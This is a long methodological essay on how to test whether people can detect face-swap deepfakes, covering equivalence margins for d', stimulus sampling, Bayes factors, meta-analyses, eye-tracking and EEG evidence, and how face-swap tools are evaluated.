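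A sensible margin for detection might be a d' of 0.2, which means 54% correct for a viewer with no bias toward either answer. People can have this much ability without knowing it. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 172 people judged real and synthetic voices and were right 54% of the time, with a d' of 0.20. The researchers could tell this was above chance only because they tested so many people.

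Whether a d' of 0.2 is negligible depends on what the swap is for. At that d', viewers who call 25% of genuine clips altered will call 32% of swaps altered. For a scammer on a single video call, the chance of arousing suspicion rises by seven percentage points. For a video with a million viewers, 70,000 more people are suspicious, and only one of them has to find the original footage to expose the swap. A claim that a widely shared swap would go unnoticed therefore needs a much smaller margin or a different kind of evidence.

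### Testing against the margin

The usual method is to run two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a true value above the upper margin, and the other checks whether they rule out one below the lower margin. If the data rule out both, the researcher can conclude that any difference is smaller than the margin. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the method for researchers who have never used it.

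The image-to-video clips from LTX 2.3 in the DF26 study are a good test case, although they are wholly generated, not face swaps. Their d' was 0.04. With 107 answers on these clips and about 1,150 on the genuine ones, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) is about 0.14 if all the answers are independent.

If the true d' were −0.2, an experiment of this size would give 0.04 or more only about 4% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit, so we can reject −0.2. If the true d' were +0.2, it would give 0.04 or less about 12% of the time, so we can't reject +0.2. The clips therefore fail the equivalence test, even though they are as close to chance as anything in that study. We can't tell from these data whether viewers can spot the clips.

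A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer with less work. The result passes if the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Here the interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.26, so the result does not pass. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate on its own side.

To plan an experiment, we can work backwards. When viewers call about 25% of both kinds of clip altered, the standard error of d' is roughly

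√(1.86 / number of answers on altered clips + 1.86 / number of answers on unaltered clips)

For an 80% chance of passing when the true d' is zero, the standard error must be no more than the margin divided by 2.93. That leads to these numbers:

| Margin (d') | Correct, with no leaning | Altered clips called altered, if F = 25% | Answers needed on each kind of clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 28% | about 3,200 |
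| 0.2 | 54% | 32% | about 800 |
| 0.3 | 56% | 35% | about 350 |

The LTX clips would have needed several times as many answers as they got.

### Clips are a sample too

The table's figures are calculated as if every answer were independent evidence, but 800 answers can come from 800 swaps or from 100 people judging the same eight. In the second case, a flickering chin in one swap would affect 100 answers.

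Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, describe this mistake in brain-scanning research. A brain region that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak" doesn't necessarily respond more to nouns than to verbs, because the difference may be due to those particular words. Similarly, if viewers miss eight swaps, that doesn't show they would miss the software's swaps in general.

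Adding participants makes the mistake worse, because the interval narrows around a result that applies only to the chosen items. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues with moderately varying items, accounting for that variation reduced the measured strength of the evidence by 67% on average with 64 participants and 16 items, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 items.

Adding viewers can't make up for having too few clips either. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* shows that when everyone judges the same items, the chance of detecting a real effect usually levels off below 100%, sometimes far below, no matter how many participants there are.

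The same ceiling applies to equivalence tests. In Köbis and colleagues' study, the gap between the four easiest videos and the other twelve implies that d' varied between videos with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The table gives the best possible chance of passing an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, under two guesses about how much d' varies between recordings. It assumes that the average swap is undetectable, that each recording has an altered and an unaltered version, and that the number of viewers is unlimited.

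| Recordings | d' varies by 0.3 | d' varies by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69% | 0% |
| 24 | 90% | 25% |
| 48 | nearly 100% | 74% |
| 96 | nearly 100% | 98% |

With 16 recordings as varied as those of Köbis and colleagues, the test can't succeed however many people watch them, because the interval is always wider than the margin.

The viewers in a study are also a sample. We learn less about people in general from twenty answers by one sharp-eyed person than from one answer by each of twenty people.

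The experiment outlined earlier, with 80 viewers and 48 recordings, gives 960 answers on swaps and 1,920 on unaltered clips. If all the answers were independent, it would have a 96% chance of passing when d' is truly zero. If d' varies by 0.3 between recordings and by 0.3 between viewers, the chance drops to about 66%. With 96 viewers and 60 recordings, it rises to about 83%. The larger experiment gives 1,440 answers on swaps, which is close to a rule of thumb for reaction-time experiments. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items.

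Researchers can analyse the results with a mixed model, which estimates how much viewers differ and how much clips differ, and widens the interval to match. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the method. A simpler remedy is to give every viewer different clips because, as Westfall and colleagues note, the ordinary analysis is correct if no two participants share any items. This design needs many face swaps, but software can make them cheaply.

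### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. One is usually that there is no difference. The researcher must specify the other, including how large the difference might be, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

For the LTX clips, the hypothesis of no difference is d' = 0. Suppose the alternative is that d' lies between 0 and 1.5, with every value equally likely. The Bayes factor compares how likely a measured d' of 0.04 is under each hypothesis. For the alternative, we average that likelihood over all values between 0 and 1.5. The likelihood at d' = 0 is about 7 times this average, which is a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of no difference.

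If the researcher expects a good generator to leave only faint traces, the alternative might instead be that d' lies between 0 and 0.3. The same calculation then gives about 1.4, which is hardly any evidence for no difference. The wide alternative did worse because it put most of its probability on large values that the data rule out. A result near zero is almost as probable under the narrow alternative as under the hypothesis of no difference.

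A Bayes factor of 7 therefore means that the clips are probably harder to spot than most fakes. It gives little evidence about whether the alterations are slightly visible. The probability that there is nothing to see also depends on how likely that seemed beforehand. Someone who first thought a visible difference four times as likely as none would end up with odds of 7 to 4 in favour of none.

Harms and Lakens analyse one invented data set, on meditation for back pain, in several ways. The 664 patients' pain changed by 1.9 mm more with meditation, on a 100 mm scale, and the difference was not significant. An equivalence test ruled out any difference as large as 9 mm, the smallest that patients notice. But the Bayes factor favouring no effect over an effect like that of other psychological treatments was only 2.95, which is weak evidence by convention. The results don't conflict, because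 the equivalence test checks whether effects of a given size can be ruled out, while the Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For face swaps, the equivalence test seems more useful, since readers of a detection study mostly want to know how visible the edits could still be.

### Averages that hide visible edits

Even a precise average of zero can come from clips that viewers respond to quite differently. Suppose viewers call 30% of the unaltered clips altered. They call half of the swaps altered 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The pooled hit rate is 30%, the same as the false-alarm rate, so d' is zero. But separately, the two halves give

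d' = z(0.50) − z(0.30) = 0 + 0.52 = 0.52

d' = z(0.10) − z(0.30) = −1.28 + 0.52 = −0.76

Viewers noticed something in the first half of the swaps but found the second half less suspicious than genuine footage, which can happen when the software smooths away blemishes or sharpens a blurry face. With enough answers, this experiment would pass the equivalence test because the two effects average to zero, but it would be wrong to conclude that the swaps look just like unaltered clips.

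The rates for individual clips would reveal the problem. If 20 people judge each clip and every swap has a true rate of 30%, luck alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 10 points. With the mixture above, it would be about 22 points.

An average score can also overstate how well viewers do on the hardest clips. In *Deepfake detection*, Korshunov and Marcel sorted 60 hand-picked deepfakes into five levels of 12, from "very easy" to "very difficult", by how visible the flaws looked to them. The full set of 120 clips also included 60 genuine ones. Sixty people at their research institute each judged 40 clips and could answer "I do not know". About 19 people judged each clip. The area under the curve for all the clips was 0.87, higher than in the other studies of moving clips, but it was probably calculated from each clip's average answer, which makes individual viewers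 look more accurate than they were.

Viewers called only 24.5% of the hardest deepfakes fake, but 71.1% of those at the "easy" level. There was an even easier level, though other papers sometimes quote 71.1% as the top of the range. Viewers judged 82.2% of the genuine clips correctly, so the false-alarm rate was at most 17.8%, since some of the remaining answers may have been "I do not know". The d' was therefore at least 0.23 for the hardest level and at least 1.48 for the "easy" one.

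Korshunov and Marcel chose the levels before anyone took the test, so the gap in scores between levels doesn't come from picking out the lowest scores afterwards. The levels overlap, though, and some clips would fit better in a different one. With only 12 clips at the hardest level, the d' for clips of that kind could be anywhere from about zero to above 0.5. Korshunov and Marcel conclude that good deepfakes confuse people in 75.5% of cases, but that figure leaves out false alarms.

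### Averages that hide sharp-eyed viewers

If one viewer in ten has a d' of 1.5 and the rest have a d' of 0, the average is 0.15, which is within the margin of 0.2. But the viewers who can detect fakes would matter a great deal to a platform that relies on users to report them.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* shows how differences between people can disappear in an average. In the study, 63 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional memory for faces, judged still pictures of real and generated faces. Their average d' was 0.02, with a 90% interval from about −0.11 to 0.16, so as a group they pass the equivalence test. But their individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.63. If all of that variation reflected real differences in ability, almost 40% of them would have a d' above 0.2.

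Some of the spread in people's scores must be luck, since each person judged a limited number of faces. To find out how much, a researcher can split each person's answers into two halves and check whether those who do well on one half also do well on the other.

The comparison groups, people with no special talent for faces, had average d' values of −0.49 and −0.47, meaning they called real photographs synthetic more often than they called synthetic faces synthetic. They could tell the two kinds of picture apart to some extent but took the wrong kind for real, so the super-recognisers, who were at chance, still did clearly better.

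### Whether the viewers could have spotted anything

Viewers who aren't paying attention score at chance on everything. A precise score near chance is therefore convincing evidence that there is nothing to see only if the same viewers could have done better in the same experiment on clips that were easier to spot.

In *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (2021), Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues showed paid online workers 1,000 pairs of still pictures, each with one real face and one synthetic one, and asked which was which. Half of the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2, and the rest were composites of several real people's faces. About 11 people judged each pair. The workers were right 49.1% of the time with the whole picture visible, 49.7% with only the face visible, and 49.7% with the lighting changed.

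Shen and colleagues concluded that people can't tell the faces apart because a test for scores above 50% was not significant. A non-significant result doesn't show that, but their data support a stronger analysis. In a forced choice, a d' of 0.2 corresponds to 55.6% correct, and all three 90% intervals lie within two points of 50%. The scores for individual pairs had a standard deviation of 16 points, and guessing alone would produce 15, so there's little sign that the average combined easy pairs with hard ones.

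The fourth experiment casts doubt on the first three. Another 66 workers saw pairs of unaltered portrait photographs and answered whether each pair showed the same person. They said "same" for 50.3% of the pairs that showed one person and 52.2% of the pairs that showed two different people. Matching strangers' faces is hard, as Shen and colleagues point out, but people usually get 60% to 90% right. A score of about 50% suggests that many workers were clicking without looking, or that something went wrong with the data. If the workers in the first three experiments were no more careful, we can learn little about synthetic faces from their 50% scores.

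Pehlivanoglu and colleagues provide better evidence about generated portraits. The students they tested had a d' of −0.06 on 200 still faces, and students from the same university, recruited for the same project, did clearly better on video. If faces vary in how suspicious they look by about 0.5, the 90% interval is about −0.18 to 0.06, just inside the margin. This is one of the few results in the field that would pass the test, but the researchers had removed any generated portraits with visible flaws.

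A researcher can check that viewers are paying attention by including some swaps with obvious flaws and scoring them separately. Korshunov and Marcel's easier levels served as this check. Viewers caught 71.1% of the "easy" deepfakes, so they were clearly trying, and their low score on the hardest ones is due to the clips. Korshunov and Marcel also asked simple questions about the previous video and dropped five people's answers.

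### Fifty-six papers at once

Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People scored 55.54% overall (95% interval 48.87% to 62.10%) and 57.31% on video alone (47.80% to 66.57%). Because both intervals include 50%, they concluded that detection was not significantly above chance. An earlier version, titled *As good as chance*, described performance as "consistently at chance level".

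The intervals don't support that description. The video interval reaches 66%, which is about what people score in many of the studies that found that they could detect deepfakes. A margin of d' = 0.2 corresponds to 46% to 54% correct, and even the central estimate is outside that range. The result is inconclusive in the same way as the LTX result, even though it pools so many studies.

It's also unclear what the 55.54% measures. In their abstract, Diel and colleagues call it both "detection rates (sensitivity)" and "detection accuracy". Sensitivity in the medical sense is the hit rate, while accuracy normally covers genuine items too, and the two have different chance levels. The video figure of 57.31% can therefore mean two things:

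| If 57.31% is | Chance level | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, with no leaning | 50% | 0.37 |
| The hit rate, with 25% false alarms | 25% | 0.86 |

The width of the intervals suggests that hit rates make up a good part of the data. If 86,155 people gave one independent answer each, the interval would be less than one point wide, but it is 13 points wide, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between studies. The interval for the 26 video results implies a standard deviation between them of about 24 points, which would put roughly one result in six below 33%. An overall accuracy that low on an evenly split set is very unusual, because viewers would have to tell the clips apart and then label them the wrong way round. Hit rates that low are common, as with Korshunov and Marcel's hardest clips. This calculation is rough because the interval also depends on how Diel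 and colleagues weighted the studies.

Two other measures point towards chance or below, but neither is strong evidence. Diel and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.64, which they say indicates 39% detection accuracy. Treating 0.64 as plain odds gives that figure (0.64/1.64). If the ratio instead compares success on fakes with success on genuine items, it shows only that people are right more often on genuine ones, as they would be if they leaned towards answering "real". Diel and colleagues also report that the d' values did not differ significantly from chance. Of the 137 results in the analysis, 67 are accuracies and 62 are odds ratios, which leaves eight for d', spread over several kinds of media. With so few and such varied results, the analysis could easily fail to detect a d' of 0.5.

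The choice of studies also lowers the scores. Diel and colleagues included only studies of high-quality deepfakes, which makes sense for judging the threat from good fakes but has the same effect as keeping the best 20 of 100 swaps. If the people choosing call a fake high-quality partly because it is hard to spot, selecting for quality also selects for low detection scores. The pool includes text, voices and still pictures too, so it doesn't give an estimate for face swaps.

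With training, AI assistance or distorted "caricatures" of the fakes, the score was 65.14% (interval 55.21% to 74.46%), which Diel and colleagues describe as above chance. But if the results with and without this help are independent, the gap of about ten points between them is not significant (p is about 0.11), so it doesn't establish that the help turns an inability into an ability.

### The same number with the opposite conclusion

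Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 51 experiments on still faces, from 36 studies with 13,197 participants. People were right 56.1% of the time, which was significantly above chance. Diel and colleagues' average was almost the same, at 55.54%, but was not significantly above chance. The two conclusions differ mainly because one average is more certain than the other, not because people did much better.

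If viewers had no bias towards answering "real" or "fake", 56.1% accuracy would correspond to a d' of about 0.31. Stockner and colleagues found that people judged real faces more accurately than fake ones, so viewers lean towards "real" and the true d' is probably slightly higher. Accuracy reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection.

They also found that results varied a lot between studies, depending on factors such as the type of deepfake, the way people answered and the year of publication. The average therefore doesn't describe any particular set of faces very well. For example, the students tested by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues were guessing on generated portraits, while the people who scored 54% on synthetic voices correctly judged about 65% of the synthetic and real faces they saw, with a d' of 0.85. Both experiments used still pictures of generated faces, but an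 average of their results would be wrong for each.

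## What an undetected edit can still change

Suppose an experiment passes every check in the last section, and viewers can't pick out a set of face swaps. Their detection score alone doesn't establish that the edited faces look natural or that people will react to them as they would to ordinary footage, though both may be true.

### From "undetected" to "natural"

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

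1. Viewers call altered clips altered no more often than they call genuine clips altered.
2. Therefore the altered clips look no different to them from the genuine ones.
3. The genuine clips look natural.
4. Therefore the altered faces look natural too, and people respond to them as they do to real faces.

Even if a near-chance score is reliable, viewers may see a difference between the clips without taking it as a sign of editing. In most studies of moving clips, viewers call about a quarter of the genuine ones fake, so a face swap can be judged real as often as the genuine clips without looking especially lifelike. People may also react differently to an altered face even if they would call it perfectly natural.

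The argument runs together three properties of an edit. An edit is undetected if viewers call altered clips altered no more often than genuine ones. It is rated natural if viewers give the face the same marks as genuine footage for how lifelike it looks and moves. It produces the same responses if people do, feel and judge what they would with genuine footage, such as reading the same emotion, looking at the same parts of the face or trusting the speaker as much. Any of these can hold while another fails:

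| Holds | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected | Rated natural | Viewers notice a stiff mouth and blame a poor recording |
| Undetected | Same responses | Viewers suspect nothing but look at the mouth more |
| Rated natural | Undetected | Will Smith looks lifelike in *The Matrix*, but viewers know that Keanu Reeves played the part |
| Rated natural | Same responses | A lifelike swap changes a speaker's apparent race, and listeners find the speaker more credible |
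| Same responses | Undetected | A clinician can see that a child's face is a swap and still reads the child's gaze correctly |
| Same responses | Rated natural | Viewers read the right emotion from a face with an odd glow |

The clinician and the Will Smith viewers are hypothetical, but researchers have reported something like each of the others.

### Flaws that viewers see and explain away

Wöhler, Zembaty and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding Perceptual Differences between Genuine and Face-Swapped Videos*, ran three experiments on how people watch swapped and genuine faces. They examined how conspicuous the flaws were, where viewers looked, whether they recognised swaps in clips of different lengths, and how they read the emotions. Becker and colleagues, who describe some of the results, report that cutting the clips to three seconds did not make the swaps harder to recognise.

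The people in the eye-tracking experiment didn't know that any clip was altered. They looked at the mouth more in swapped clips than in genuine ones, but only when the swap had visible flaws. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports the same shift towards the mouth in FakeET, a set of eye-tracking and brain recordings that Gupta, Chugh and colleagues published in 2020. It attributes the shift to the mouth usually looking unnatural when a person with a swapped face speaks, at least with the software of that time.

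In the doctoral thesis *Investigating the Perceived Authenticity and Communicative Abilities of Face-Swapped Portrait Videos* (2023), Wöhler found that viewers could report visible flaws but usually attributed them to video quality and did not suspect a face swap. Because their gaze still differed, Wöhler suggests that they may have perceived some differences only subconsciously.

If gaze shifted only for swaps with visible flaws, the simpler and probably correct explanation is that viewers consciously noticed the flaws but mistook their cause. Most people have seen a bad connection smear someone's teeth or smudge their chin on video. To detect an edit, a viewer has to notice something odd and attribute it to editing, and an unwarned viewer has little reason to suspect editing. A low detection score from unwarned viewers is therefore weak evidence that the faces looked natural.

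Not every study has found a difference in gaze between deepfakes and genuine clips. Holmes and colleagues found little difference, and so did *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026), the experiment with the clips of Barack Obama. Both studies had few participants. Gaze also depends on the kind of flaw, since a swap with flaws at the hairline but not the mouth wouldn't draw the eyes to the mouth.

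### Whether the face conveys the same emotion

Wöhler and colleagues also tested whether a face swap conveys emotion as well as the original recording. According to Becker and colleagues, Wöhler's team took three-second clips, each showing one of ten expressions, from longer interviews and made a face-swapped version of each. They told participants that some clips were manipulated.

People recognised disgust less well in the face swaps than in the unaltered videos, but recognised the other expressions about equally well. They rated cluelessness, disgust and surprise as less intense in the swaps, and disagreement and thinking as less sincere. Happiness, fear, sadness and anger seemed much the same in both.

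If the researchers compared all ten expressions on recognition, intensity and sincerity, these six differences came from thirty comparisons. Chance alone would produce one or two, and the swapped faces did worse in all six, so some of the loss is probably real. Disgust shows mainly in a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip, and software that smooths the skin could easily weaken both.

But a swap also replaces one person's face with another's, and some faces look more surprised or more sincere than others regardless of what the person feels. Part of the difference may come from the new face rather than the editing. The ideal control would be genuine footage of the inserted person giving the same performance, but as Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *DirectSwap*, real footage can't show two people making exactly the same movements in the same scene. The self-swap described earlier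 is a practical substitute.

Becker and colleagues kept the identity constant in another way. They started with recordings of ten actors, each posing happiness, anger, fear and sadness. For each of the 40 recordings, they made a deepfake that showed the same actor's whole head with someone else's movements. They also made a morph, a computer-generated transition between stills of the neutral face and the full expression. Every clip lasted 1.2 seconds.

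The 93 viewers, who knew nothing about the editing, rated all 120 clips from 1 to 5 for how strong the expression was and how genuine the emotion seemed. On average they rated the deepfakes and the recordings alike. They rated the morphs as weaker overall, and morphed happiness and sadness as less genuine. The match between deepfakes and recordings is more convincing because these viewers' ratings did drop when the movement was wrong.

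The Bayes factors in favour of no difference between deepfakes and recordings were 8.2 for strength and 7.6 for genuineness. Becker and colleagues call the first "strong" evidence, although on the scale they cite anything from 3 to 10 is moderate. Even if the 93 participants had given both kinds of clip identical average ratings, the factor would have been only about 8.7, assuming the researchers used their software's default settings. The published factors imply average differences of about 0.05 standard deviations or less, with 90% intervals that reach a little past 0.2. These intervals allow a small difference but rule out a moderate one.

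However, the result covers a narrow set of clips. All 40 deepfakes took their movements from eight performances, one for each combination of emotion and sex, and other performances might have given different results. Viewers rated the deepfakes, but not the recordings or the morphs, as slightly weaker in the second half of the task, perhaps because they noticed the repetition. The researchers had filtered the grain out of the genuine recordings because the deepfakes had none, so the study compared how the faces moved rather than whether the whole picture looked as if it came from a camera. The deepfakes were also whole-head edits of posed expressions, without the blending edge of a face swap.

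When asked at the end whether anything had seemed unusual, viewers said the deepfakes seemed to have a filter or high contrast, or looked "glowy", but they rarely suspected the faces were fake. Some also thought the genuine recordings were computer-generated. So viewers explained the deepfakes' unusual look as a visual effect and read the emotions in the same way.

Motion may even have hidden a difference between the deepfakes and the recordings. In a follow-up, 26 people rated the strength of expression in single frames. Neutral faces averaged 2.64 in the deepfakes and 2.49 in the recordings, which the researchers count as strong evidence of a difference. They suspect that the deepfakes' neutral frames contained traces of the coming expression. In the moving clips, where these frames lasted a fifth of a second, the ratings did not differ.

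### Responses that ought to change

Viewers should respond differently in some ways to a face swap than to the original recording, because the edit changes who appears to be speaking. Becker and colleagues describe a study by Haut and colleagues, who used deepfakes to change the apparent race of speakers. Viewers found speakers more credible when they appeared white. The same change in a photograph had no effect. If anything, the difference in credibility suggests that viewers responded to the edited faces as they would to real ones, not that the faces looked unnatural.

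In *Personality Analysis of Face Swaps*, Wöhler, Castillo and Magnor asked people to judge the personality, eeriness and appeal of swapped and real individuals. People perceived the swaps much as they perceived real humans. The body and movements, which come from the original performer, influenced the judgements more than the inserted face did, especially for extroversion and conscientiousness.

A face swap changes a speaker's appearance but leaves the personality roughly constant, which researchers who want to vary appearance will probably welcome. A scammer who uses an executive's face also keeps his own manner, so a colleague might find the executive strangely hesitant that day without suspecting an edit.

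People can also respond normally to faces that look artificial. Becker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people rated interactions with less realistic computer-generated faces as closer to interactions with real humans. One proposed reason is that cruder faces avoid the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at faces that are almost lifelike. A nearly perfect swap could therefore bother viewers more than a plainly artificial one.

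### Swaps that viewers notice and still find natural

A 360° camera films everyone around it, so people who publish such footage often have to hide the faces of passers-by. *Investigating the Perception of Facial Anonymization Techniques in 360° Videos* (Wöhler, Ikehata and Aizawa, 2024) compared black boxes, blurring and face swaps that gave everybody in the street the same computer-generated face. Twenty people watched on an ordinary screen and twenty others in a headset. They saw 16 silent 30-second scenes, four of them unaltered, and said after each one whether it had been anonymised and how.

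People in the headset correctly named the face swap 42.5% of the time, and they called 12.5% of the unaltered scenes anonymised. Their sensitivity was therefore at least

d' = z(0.425) − z(0.125) = −0.19 + 1.15 = 0.96

which is about as good as Groh and colleagues' recruited viewers. (On the ordinary screen, viewers named 32.5% of the swaps and called 41% of the unaltered scenes anonymised, so the swaps hardly stood out.)

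The headset viewers also rated how real the experience felt, and they scored the swapped and original videos significantly higher than the blurred or boxed ones. The originals scored highest on average, but the difference between them and the swaps was not significant. With 20 viewers, the study could have missed a modest gap. Viewers felt almost as present in the scene with the swaps as with the originals, even though they could often spot the swaps.

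In interviews afterwards, the headset viewers described the face swaps as natural 11 times and reported discomfort 8 times. Much of the discomfort came from specific failures, such as a face that flickered because the detector lost it or didn't sit properly on the head. One person found it scary that several people had the same face. Average ratings of naturalness can obscure this discomfort, because a swap may look fine except for two alarming seconds out of 30.

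Viewers in this experiment rated videos as more realistic and less distracting when they hadn't noticed any anonymisation. This is weak evidence that undetected edits look natural, because the question was whether the anonymisation had reduced the realism, and someone who saw none could hardly say yes. A better test would ask how natural the people in the video looked, without mentioning anonymisation, and compare the answers with those for unaltered scenes.

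### How the makers of face-swapping tools measure quality

User studies in papers on new face-swapping tools can rank the tools, but they can't show how close the best one comes to genuine footage. Even the rankings need careful interpretation.

The 15 people in the *GaussianSwap* study preferred the new tool to all five rivals for identity, steadiness and image quality, choosing it 56% to 100% of the time. The published percentages suggest that most rivals appeared in only three pairs of videos, which would give 45 answers per rival for each quality. The lowest result, 56% for steadiness against an older tool called SimSwap, would then be 25 answers out of 45. Its 95% interval runs from about 41% to 70%, so the two tools may be equally steady.

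Viewers preferred GaussianSwap's image quality to that of another competing tool, CanonSwap, 91% of the time. By the forced-choice formula, that puts GaussianSwap √2 × z(0.91) = 1.9 standard deviations ahead. The researchers could also have measured its distance from genuine video by having viewers compare the two in the same way. If viewers preferred the genuine video in 76% of pairs, for example, GaussianSwap would be one standard deviation behind it.

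Wang and colleagues ran a much larger study of DirectSwap, a tool that replaces the whole head, including the hair. Their 102 raters made 887 judgements on 60 cases. For each case, they saw the outputs of five tools side by side, ticked those that satisfied them on each of identity, expression, natural blending and steadiness, and chose the best output or "none". Raters accepted the blending in 98% of DirectSwap's videos and 71% of the next best tool's, and they picked DirectSwap as the best 92% of the time.

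With so many judgements, the ranking is solid. The 98% is harder to interpret, because raters knew they were looking at edits and saw each one beside four others, some of them poor. An edit may look natural next to one that flickers but not on its own. For half of the cases, the researchers had the genuine recording that a perfect swap would reproduce, and they used it for their automatic measures. If they had also included it among the options, its acceptance rate would have shown how much room for improvement was left.

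The ten volunteers in the *DiffSwap++* study rated still pictures from four tools on how well each kept the inserted person's identity and the performer's expression and pose. The paper's introduction says the study confirms that the new tool's swaps are more realistic and convincing, but nobody asked the volunteers about realism. The new tool scored higher on identity than its closest rival, 3.46 to 3.20, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26).

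The volunteers rated the older DiffSwap highest for expression (3.57) and pose (4.11), though it often leaves the performer's face nearly intact. Software that returned the picture unchanged would score even higher on both.

The main automatic measure of realism, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), has the same weakness. It compares the overall statistics of a batch of generated pictures with those of a batch of real ones, and a lower score is better. The researchers use it to indicate how hard the swaps are to detect. On one of their two test sets, DiffSwap scored 6.21 and DiffSwap++ 6.57, so the older tool scored as slightly more realistic. But a recognition program matched only 35% of DiffSwap's pictures to the person whose face was inserted, compared with 95% for DiffSwap++. A good FID, like a low detection score, therefore means little without the identity check described earlier.

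These studies are useful for someone choosing a tool, and researchers can use them to pick convincing swaps for a detection experiment.

### Signals in the brain

Viewers' brains might respond differently to altered clips even when the viewers can't say which clips are altered. Arisoy and colleagues summarise two EEG studies of this. Moshel and colleagues (2022) could reliably tell from the recordings whether a person was looking at a real or an AI-generated picture of a face, although the participants often misjudged the pictures. Gupta and colleagues, who collected the FakeET recordings to help train detection software, showed people videos of unfamiliar paid actors. A program trained on the EEG data separated fake from real with an area under the curve of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

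An area of 0.55 corresponds to a d' of only about 0.18, which is below the margin of 0.2 suggested earlier and far below what people achieve in most studies by simply answering the question. So these recordings give no sign that the brain holds much information that viewers fail to use, though noise in EEG may also produce a weak result.

If a program can detect a difference in a viewer's brain recordings, that doesn't show that the viewer felt one. The visual system responds to brightness, contrast and fine detail whether or not they mean anything to the person. If someone watched the same genuine clip at two slightly different brightness levels, a program might well learn to tell the recordings apart, but that wouldn't show that the brighter clip seemed unnatural. Face swaps often have smoother skin than the footage around them, which could also produce a detectable difference in the recordings.

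Eye movements are another possible source of the signal, because EEG electrodes pick up the electrical activity they produce. If viewers look at the mouth more in swapped clips, a program could learn to recognise those eye movements. The signal would then be real, but it would come from where people looked, not from a hidden sense that the face was false.

The signal would mean more if it predicted what viewers experienced. A researcher could ask viewers to rate how lifelike each clip looked and check whether the clips with the strongest signal got the lowest ratings. If the signal separated altered from genuine clips but was unrelated to the ratings, it would probably reflect differences in the picture rather than how natural the face seemed.

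Failing to find a signal proves just as little. The EEG recordings of Arisoy and colleagues missed differences that viewers reported, so they could just as easily have missed one that viewers did not report.

### Faces that look more real than photographs

Viewers sometimes judge fakes to be real more often than they do real pictures. Miller and colleagues (2023) call this AI hyperrealism. Their participants judged still, wholly generated faces of white people to be human more often than photographs of actual white people.

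Psychologists led by Natalie Ebner at the University of Florida have looked for the pattern with brain scans. In their study, 126 people aged 18 to 89 lay in a scanner and rated how real 80 faces looked, half of them photographs and half AI-generated. Both younger and older adults rated the generated faces as more real than the photographs, and the effect was stronger in older adults (University of Florida, *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why*, 2026).

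The scans showed less activity for generated faces in the anterior insula, a region that helps people notice important or suspicious information. The weaker the response, the more real people thought the generated faces were. Ebner suggests that this weaker response may explain why the faces are so convincing. But the data fit the reverse explanation equally well, in which people first decide that a face is real, then have less to be suspicious about, and so show less insula activity. Insula activity also can't explain the effect of age, since it did not differ significantly between the younger and older groups.

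Hyperrealism is easy to mistake for chance performance. Suppose viewers call 40% of photographs generated but only 25% of generated faces. Their sensitivity is

d' = z(0.25) − z(0.40) = −0.67 + 0.25 = −0.42

and they are right 42.5% of the time. A researcher who tests only whether people do better than 50% will report that they can't tell the difference. In fact they take the cues the wrong way round, as did the ordinary viewers whom the last section compared with super-recognisers.

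So these generated faces do not look just like photographs. Ebner attributes the effect to averaging. A generator that has learned from many faces tends to produce typical ones, with fewer distinctive features. People find typical faces familiar, attractive and easy to process, and they may mistake that ease for a sign that the face is real.

This probably applies only weakly to face swaps. The software has to reproduce a particular person's face, including its unusual features, fit it to someone else's head, and make it move convincingly. In nearly all of the experiments on moving swaps described earlier, viewers called altered clips fake more often than genuine ones, so on average the swaps looked less real.

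A weaker version of the effect is still possible. A tool that works from a single photograph smooths away blemishes. It also has to estimate how the face looks from other angles, and those estimates may make the face look more typical.

### When going unnoticed is enough

Detection may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a clip. Arisoy and colleagues concede this about their own brain recordings. They write that if a viewer rejects a fake only unconsciously, the viewer takes no protective action and the attack still succeeds.

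Failure to detect face swaps is also much stronger evidence that they look natural when the experiment gives viewers every chance to succeed. Suppose swapped faces look less natural than genuine ones by half a standard deviation. A viewer who calls a clip altered whenever it looks less natural than some fixed cutoff would have a d' of 0.5. Viewers could therefore use any difference in how natural the faces look to detect the edit. If attentive viewers know to look for oddness, see matched clips and still have a d' below 0.2, the swaps can't look much less natural to them than the genuine footage.

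Telling viewers after each practice clip whether they were right is an important part of such an experiment, because they may see a difference and misread it. Some will take smooth skin as a sign of a real face, as people do with hyperreal portraits, while others will read it correctly, so their scores cancel out. Feedback lets viewers correct this mistake. If their scores stay at chance even then, the most likely reason is that there is no difference they can use.

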